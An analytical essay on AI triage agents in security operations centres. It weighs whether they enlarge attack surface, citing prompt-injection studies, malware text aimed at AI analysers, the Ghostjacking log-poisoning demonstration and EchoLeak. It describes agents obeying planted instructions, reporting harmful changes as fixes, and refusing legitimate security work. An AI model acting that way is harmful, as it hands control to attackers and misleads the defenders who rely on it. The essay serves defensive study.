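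The main argument for letting an agent act on its own is speed. Some intrusions now take only about three hours, and an agent can reach a verdict in seconds, even when human analysts are asleep. But at a precision of 7%, an agent that blocked everything it escalated would interrupt about 13 harmless activities for every real attack.

Whether that is acceptable depends on what an interruption costs. If locking an account for an hour costs $100, 13 mistakes cost $1,300, and automatic locking pays off if it prevents more than $1,300 of damage per real attack on average. Many intrusions cost far more than that, but the calculation should include only the damage that a person would have been too late to prevent. Some mistakes could also cost far more than $100, such as shutting down a hospital's server. A SOC would therefore need to do this calculation separately for each kind of action.

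The agent also acts without approval when it closes an alert, though this gets less attention in the dispute. Wrongly closed alerts are harder to notice than wrongful lockouts, because a locked-out employee will call to complain. In the example, the agent would close about 98,800 alerts a day, including about three real attacks. If staff rechecked a random 1% of those closures, nearly 1,000 a day, they would find a missed attack only about once every five weeks. A SOC could measure the agent's mistakes much faster by staging harmless attacks and counting how many of the resulting alerts the agent closes.

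## The argument that AI adds attack surface

When a SOC hands its alerts to a language model agent, it also hands the agent text that attackers wrote. Security staff use "attack surface" for all the points at which an attacker could try to enter a system or influence it, and some of them argue that AI analysts enlarge it. The full argument has four premises:

1. Software that reads an attacker's input and can act on it adds attack surface.
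2. Language models do not reliably separate instructions from data.
3. AI that does security work has to read what attackers write.
4. The exposure this adds outweighs the protection.

Someone who accepts every line of the argument except the last must admit that security AI brings a new risk, but can still think the risk is worth taking. Attackers' own AI agents are a separate issue, because they make attackers more capable without adding a point of entry to the defender's systems.

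### Programs that read hostile input

Security software has read hostile input for decades. An antivirus program opens every suspicious file that reaches a computer, usually with more privileges than the user has, so an attacker can exploit a flaw in the code that opens the file. In 2016, Google's Project Zero reported that Symantec's products unpacked compressed programs inside the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, and that the unpacking code had memory errors. An attacker could take over a machine by emailing it a file, even if nobody opened the file. The next year, the same team found a serious flaw in the engine behind Windows Defender.

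Privileged security software can also do great harm with no attacker involved. Part of CrowdStrike's endpoint product, Falcon, runs in the Windows kernel so that it can monitor the whole system and malware cannot easily switch it off. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a faulty file of detection data. The file made Falcon check a 21st value when the program supplied only 20, and reading the missing value crashed Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million machines had already received it. Many of them crashed again at every restart until someone repaired them by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations.

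The outage shows how much damage a trusted program can do when it fails, but not how often attackers exploit such programs, and few companies gave up endpoint protection because of it. The premise about hostile input is true, but it applies to every scanner, so an objector can fairly ask what is special about AI.

One possible objection to the comparison with antivirus is that ordinary software flaws take skill to find and can be fixed. Symantec and Microsoft patched theirs, and CrowdStrike corrected its file within hours. The comparison would be much less reassuring if a language model had a weakness that no patch could remove and that anyone who can write a sentence could exploit.

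### Instructions and data in one stream of text

Prompt injection is text planted in material a language model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in their CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model does so.

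David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warns against treating prompt injection like SQL injection. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the database its command and the visitor's entry separately, so that the database never runs the entry as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it receives all text as one sequence of tokens (pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Developers can train a model to favour their own text, or mark a document as data, but those measures only make the model less likely to follow an attacker's instructions. David C therefore thinks there may never be a complete fix.

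In April 2026, Shah tested how often eight models made this mistake while working as agents that investigate faults in cloud systems (*LogJack*, 2026). The agents read logs and error reports and could run commands to fix the faults. Shah planted 32 malicious commands, some with obvious markers and others disguised as repair steps from a company manual, and tested each one five times per model. The test program intercepted the commands, so none took effect. Shah also included ten harmless logs for comparison.

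| Model | Issued the planted command | Issued any dangerous command | Issued a dangerous command on harmless logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% |
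| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% |

Some of these results look different when compared with those on harmless logs. Llama issued dangerous commands on 44% of the harmless logs, so part of its problem is that it acts on almost any command it reads, even without an attacker. Opus 4.6 issued them slightly more often on harmless logs than on malicious ones, so its 15.6% rate is not evidence that the planted text influenced it. Sonnet 4.6 never issued a planted command, but it issued other dangerous commands in 19.4% of the malicious trials and in none of the harmless ones. The planted text apparently affected it, though not in the way the attacker wanted.

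Recognising an attack did not always prevent harm. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro judged a planted command suspicious and removed a web address from it, but still issued the rest, which would have changed a setting on a live system. Disguise also helped attacks succeed. GPT-4o resisted one obvious order in all five trials but issued a disguised command, which cited an invented procedure number, in all five.

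A model can mislead a SOC without running any commands. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) had a model read log entries and label them, summarise them or recommend a response. They planted text in 120 malicious entries in each test, using four kinds of text and four ways of protecting the model. With a bare prompt, the planted text succeeded in 26.6% of cases on average. The best protection, which restricted the model to a few fixed answers, cut that to 11.8%.

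Some kinds of text were more effective than those averages indicate. Direct orders to ignore earlier instructions never got an attack labelled harmless, and text disguised as encoded data failed everywhere. But a forged note from a security administrator got 68% of attacks labelled harmless under the bare prompt, and text imitating the end of the log, followed by a reassuring verdict, spoiled 96% of the summaries. An attacker who used the most effective kind of text for each task would have succeeded about 68% of the time against the bare prompt and 30% against fixed answers. Removing suspicious phrases from the input brought the rate to 26%, though the difference from fixed answers is small enough to be chance.

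Most of the spoiled summaries left out the attack or understated its seriousness. Few explicitly described it as harmless, so a check that looked only for the word "benign" would have missed nearly all of them.

Pandey and Bhujang tested only one model, GPT-4o-mini, which was already old by 2026, on logs they generated themselves. Results like these also go out of date quickly. Their simulated analyst, built from earlier research, predicted that blunt orders would work 92% of the time, but they never worked on the real model. Other tests have found much higher success rates against real models. Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*, report an average success rate of 83.4% against three commercial models, and 76.4% for a version that split the planted text across several log entries to get past filters.

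### What the spread between models implies

The eight models in LogJack failed at very different rates, so failure does not follow directly from the way language models work. Much of the difference probably comes from how developers train their models, which they can improve. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, the attack success rate on one standard test after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5.

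More capable AI models do not seem to be more resistant to attack. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a public competition, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to manipulate 13 models. Some attempts succeeded against every model, with success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the link between capability and resistance was weak. Participants could see the agent's conversation and knew which action to aim for, which real attackers usually don't, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as upper bounds for single-turn attacks.

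The same model can also be safe in one setting and vulnerable in another, so a buyer who sees results from only one setting may miss the risk in the other. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, which show that all 200 attack attempts failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model controlled a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt.

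A low success rate per attempt is also less reassuring when attackers can easily retry. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 139 attempts, and a web server can log that many requests in a minute. Real attempts are not independent, though. At 17.8% each, independent attempts on Opus 4.6 would have passed a 99% cumulative success rate within 24 tries, but the actual rate was 78.6% after 200. Attacks seem to fail almost every time in some situations and succeed quickly in others.

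This is evidence against the claim that the models are all about equally easy to steer, though it doesn't show that they are reliable. A company therefore has to test the particular combination of model, tools and instructions it plans to use.

### What an AI analyst has to read

Much of a log is copied from what a visitor sent, such as the web address requested, the browser name or the username tried at a login page. Pandey and Bhujang point out that an attack and the text meant to make it look harmless can arrive in the same request, and the defender's logging then passes both to the model. Emails, scripts and malware files also come from attackers.

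Some of this planted text may never reach the agents, because logging systems shorten and rewrite what they receive. Seymour's *Poisoning the SOC* investigates which fields carry it all the way to the agents in a real company's system. Generated logs cannot answer that question.

A well-designed tool can also read less. *Parser-Free Querying of Security Logs* (2026) describes Sieve, in which a language model sees sample lines from a log, infers their format and writes a program to search the rest. A sentence planted in the log can influence the model only if it is among the samples. Another tool might give its model only counts and times. But the evidence that separates an intruder from an administrator is often in text the intruder chose, such as a command line or a script. A model that saw none of this text would investigate poorly, so the premise that AI must read attackers' text holds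 for most of the work that SOCs want it to do.

At least one malware author has tried to manipulate AI models that examine malware. In June 2025, someone in the Netherlands uploaded a sample to VirusTotal that its author had named Skynet. Check Point Research found that it contained text addressed to any AI model that might examine the file. Check Point's *AI Evasion* reports that the attempt failed but predicts that such techniques will improve.

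A more elaborate attempt appeared a year later. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes a backdoor for Apple computers that steals browser data and stored passwords and gives its operators a command line on the victim's machine. SentinelLABS, the research team at the security firm SentinelOne, links it with high confidence to North Korean activity. The file contains 38 fake system messages about expired credentials, full disks, exhausted memory and repeated failures, written to look as though they came from the software that runs an AI analysis tool. Skynet's author tried to persuade a model, whereas this text seems meant to make the model's own session look broken so that it stops or refuses to continue.

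SentinelLABS examined the file without running it and did not test the messages on working AI tools, so nobody has shown that they fool any. By 23 June, a month after the file was uploaded to VirusTotal, none of the site's scanners that inspect files without running them had flagged it. Most of those scanners are not language models, so the fake messages probably had nothing to do with this. The messages could help defenders, since ordinary programs would not normally contain 38 fake error reports and a signature could look for them.

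ESET, another security firm, found a simpler trick in a real attack on a target in Ukraine. The Russia-aligned attackers put a request for help building a nuclear weapon in a script comment, which has no effect when the script runs. ESET thinks the comment was meant to make an AI scanner refuse to analyze the file before it reached the malicious part. ESET does not report whether this worked. It is a plausible thing to try, though, because models sometimes refuse legitimate security work even when nobody is trying to trigger a refusal, as Claude Fable 5 did in the Splunk exercise.

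If the SOC treats an unfinished analysis as a clean result, the trick hides the malware, but if it sends the file to a person, the trick draws attention to it. ESET recommends that a missing answer should trigger further checks. That protects the SOC against the malware, but an attacker could still send many such files to keep analysts busy. Attacks can also reduce the useful work an AI agent does even when it mostly resists them. In *INFUSE* (2026), a test of prompt injection on AI agents, Claude Haiku 4.5 was compromised in only 8.4% of attacks, but the share of its ordinary tasks it completed fell from 75.0% to 52.6%.

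### Ghostjacking

In August 2026, the security startup Tenet showed at the DEF CON conference that an attacker can use a firewall's records to steer an AI agent. SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* describes the main demonstration. The attacker sends a company's website a request that its firewall, run by Cloudflare, is sure to block. The firewall correctly blocks the request and records it word for word. Later, an analyst asks an AI agent to review what the firewall has blocked. The agent finds text in the record that looks like a security finding with a recommended fix, and applies the fix, which redirects the company's web and email traffic to the attacker. The agent then reports the problem as resolved.

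Tenet used the same idea against two services that collect error reports, Datadog and Sentry. Both accept reports from anyone with a key, and companies often leave these keys in the public code of their web pages. Tenet found more than 2,700 such keys for Datadog and nearly 2,400 for Sentry. Sentry's own AI agent read a fake report and presented the attacker's fix as its own conclusion, which a coding agent then accepted.

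According to SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections*, the Cloudflare attack worked 90% of the time against Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6, the model that issued none of the planted commands in LogJack. The two tests differ in several ways, but an important one is how the attacks were developed. Shah wrote a fixed set of commands in advance, while Tenet had one AI agent refine the attack against another, using each refusal as a clue to what the target would accept. A score against fixed attacks is therefore a weak guide to what a persistent attacker could achieve, just as a malware classifier's ordinary detection rate is a weak guide to how well it resists evasion.

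Tenet sells protection against this kind of attack, and press coverage made the danger sound wider than Tenet's evidence showed. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* (2026) reports that half of Fortune 500 companies are vulnerable. The figure seems to come from the share that use Cloudflare (42%) or Datadog (48%), but a company is exposed only if it also connects an agent that can both read the logs and make changes. Tenet identified 48 organisations with a potentially susceptible Cloudflare setup, including six in the Fortune 500. There may be many more, since only some of these setups are visible from outside. The attacks themselves were demonstrations and did not target real victims.

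Most of the agents involved were coding assistants and general-purpose tools, not the specialised triage agents that SOCs buy. The difference matters less than it seems, because the agents involved were doing a security analyst's job, and the attack was harmful because they had permission to change things.

### Whether the exposure outweighs the protection

An AI analyst can do harm by missing attacks or by doing something the attacker wants. The evidence about missed attacks comes mainly from Canale, who simulated a 200-person company with attacks hidden among about 415,000 events a day. Fusion software combined weak signals into alerts, and a language model then decided which alerts to close.

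The two models that Canale tested closed about 90% of the false alarms. Although nobody had tried to deceive them, they also closed so many real alerts that 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks the software had detected had no alerts left.

When Canale added planted text, orders to classify an event as harmless almost never worked. They caused one wrong closure by the smaller model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and none by Gemini 4. Plausible excuses worked much better, such as a claim that engineers had authorised a debugging tool for an urgent repair. An automated attacker wrote the excuses into fields it could control, saw only whether the alert was closed, and tried again. Excluding attacks that Flash-Lite dismissed even without planted text, the attacker got 22% dismissed on the first attempt and 56% within eight. Against Gemini 4, it got 17% dismissed on the first attempt and still only 17% within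 four.

These excuses contain no instructions, so they are not prompt injection in the strict sense. A model that separated instructions from data perfectly might still treat them as true. A human analyst might believe them too, but could also call the engineers and ask. Fixing the weakness that David C describes would therefore remove only part of the exposure. An agent also needs a way to check claims against a source the attacker cannot write to.

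Canale responded by limiting which alerts the model could close. In the final design, rare and severe signals go directly to analysts, as does any alert above a set risk level. Over three simulated periods, the software detected 127 attacks, and 102 of them reached analysts whatever the model decided. The other 25 depended on the model, so even a model entirely under an attacker's control could have hidden no more than a fifth of the detected attacks. Gemini 4 hid none of the 25 and cut false alarms from 17.8 a day to 5.8. On three new simulated periods, it hid four of 23. The automated attacker tried to hide seven attacks under this design and failed each time, though seven is a small number.

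Whether twelve fewer false alarms a day are worth four missed attacks depends on how busy the analysts are. A team that can read 18 false alarms a day has little reason to take the risk. But the organisation in the base-rate example receives 100,089 alerts a day, of which only 90 are real. If the best agent in the replay test by Tsegai and colleagues kept its error rates there, it would pass on about 1,260 alerts, including 87 of the real ones. Without the agent, analysts who read 1,260 alerts at random could expect to find about one real attack.

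By that comparison, attackers would have to hide almost 99% of the real alerts from the agent to make it no better than chance. No test of log text reported here comes close to that rate against a protected model. The comparison is too favorable to the agent, because a SOC without one would read alerts by severity rather than at random, and because attackers could also flood analysts by planting text that makes harmless events look alarming. Still, a SOC loses little when the agent misses an alert that analysts would never have read.

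The tradeoff is quite different for an agent that can act. In the Cloudflare demonstration, the firewall had already stopped the request, but the agent then redirected a company's email, which an unread alert could not have done. AI thus turned a harmless event into a harmful one. The CrowdStrike outage showed that the damage from a trusted program depends on its permissions, and a company that gives an agent broad powers over its network has no comparable record of years of use to weigh against the risk.

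The premise that an agent adds more exposure than protection is therefore probably false for one that reads a long queue and can only advise, but quite possibly true for one that reads strangers' text and changes important systems without supervision. Vendors and critics disagree in large part because they have different agents in mind.

### Permissions, isolation and approval

The most dependable defence is to give the agent no permissions that could do harm. Shah notes that an agent able only to read logs cannot run an attacker's command, even if planted text succeeds in manipulating it. David C recommends assuming that an attacker can use any tool the model can reach, and quotes a rule that a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. Taken literally, the rule would make an AI analyst useless, because the analyst reads web requests from strangers,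 who have no right to search the company's logs. A SOC could apply the rule only to actions that make changes and let the agent search freely. The agent that analysts used at the university SOC had permissions of this kind.

Telling an agent not to act is a weaker safeguard than removing the tool it would use. When Shah added an instruction to report findings without carrying out any fixes, seven of the eight models issued planted commands in fewer than 2% of trials. Llama still did so in 30%, which removing the tool would have prevented.

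A read-only agent could still leak what it reads, so isolation matters too. Sieve runs its generated programs without outbound network access, so a program that an attacker had influenced could reveal data only to the analyst who asked for it. Tenet advises companies to block agents' outbound connections by default. Such a block would have stopped the attacks through Datadog and Sentry, in which the agent downloaded the attacker's program. It probably would not have stopped the Cloudflare attack, because the agent made the change through a connection that the company had deliberately given it.

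Human approval covers such cases. Shah suggests letting an agent read data without approval, requiring a person's approval for changes, and blocking any command that alters access rights. Approval adds delay, because a request can go unanswered for as long as an alert can. A SOC could exempt the mildest actions, such as making a user log in again, because they would be of little use to an attacker.

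Approval also works only if the person sees what the agent is about to do. Dziemian and colleagues ran a competition in which, for most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent's final answer gave no sign of it. Thousands of attempts met that condition. The agent in the Cloudflare demonstration reported success. An approval screen should therefore show the exact command and the log entry that prompted it, not the agent's account of why the change is needed. Even then, people who have approved many sensible requests may stop reading new ones, as analysts do with alerts.

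Filters that look for planted instructions are the least convincing protection for logs. Shah ran the planted text through filters from the three largest cloud companies. Microsoft's caught one of the 32 commands and Google's caught none, while Amazon's did not inspect what an agent's tools returned. An open-source filter also caught one. Every filter that could inspect such text recognised the same commands when Shah removed the surrounding log entries, so those entries had been enough to hide them. David C also doubts lists of forbidden phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction endlessly.

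Several layers of defense work better together. Karanjai and colleagues combined input filters, a more careful prompt and output checks, which cut successful attacks by about 90%, though 8.4% still got through. The Decoder reports that 3.7% of web browsing attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded without extra protection, and that none succeeded in 129 test scenarios when one program scanned incoming text and another blocked dangerous actions. Those are Anthropic's own results, and with no failures in 129 scenarios, the true failure rate could still be as high as 2.3% at the 95% confidence level.

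Prompt injection also leaves evidence, a point often left out of the argument that AI adds attack surface. An attacker usually needs several attempts to find wording that works, and David C recommends logging the model's inputs, outputs and failed tool calls so that someone can notice those attempts. In LogJack, Claude Sonnet 4.6 pointed out the planted text in 72% of the trials. A SOC that treated each such remark as an alert would gain a new way to detect attacks on the surface that AI added.

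### Assistants outside the security team

Many of the AI tools that read outsiders' text in a company are not security tools. In June 2025, the firm Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that uses a company's emails and documents to answer questions. An attacker could send an employee an email with hidden instructions, which the employee did not have to open. When the employee later asked Copilot a related question, the assistant could retrieve the email along with confidential material and put some of that material in a web address that the employee's browser contacted automatically. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said that no customer had been affected.

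EchoLeak is a clear example of AI adding attack surface, but it is weak evidence against using AI in the SOC. Assistants like Copilot exist to save office workers time, so their risk should be weighed against that benefit rather than against better protection. A company that refused to use AI on its security alerts would still have the assistant and would still have to monitor it.

Monitoring AI tools also creates work. The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) covers about 16.9 million alerts from one security firm's customers. About 73,000 of them, or 0.43%, came from the use of AI tools, and the monthly number of these alerts rose by 685% between February and June 2026. Coding agents cause most of them because they open command lines, read stored passwords and download software, as an intruder would. The firm classed 94.1% of the AI-related alerts as noise and 0.02%, or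 about 15 alerts, as real attacks.

The AI share of all alerts is still small, and would reach about 3.4% if it grew as much again. But each harmless agent that behaves like an intruder raises the false-positive rate of any detector looking for intruders, and exclusions written to suppress those false alerts could also hide an attacker's agent. The firm classified the remaining 5.8% of the AI alerts, about 4,200, as genuine risks that nobody had yet exploited. One example was a coding agent running with its permission checks switched off. If it also read error reports from outside the company, it would lack the approval step that Tenet recommends against Ghostjacking.
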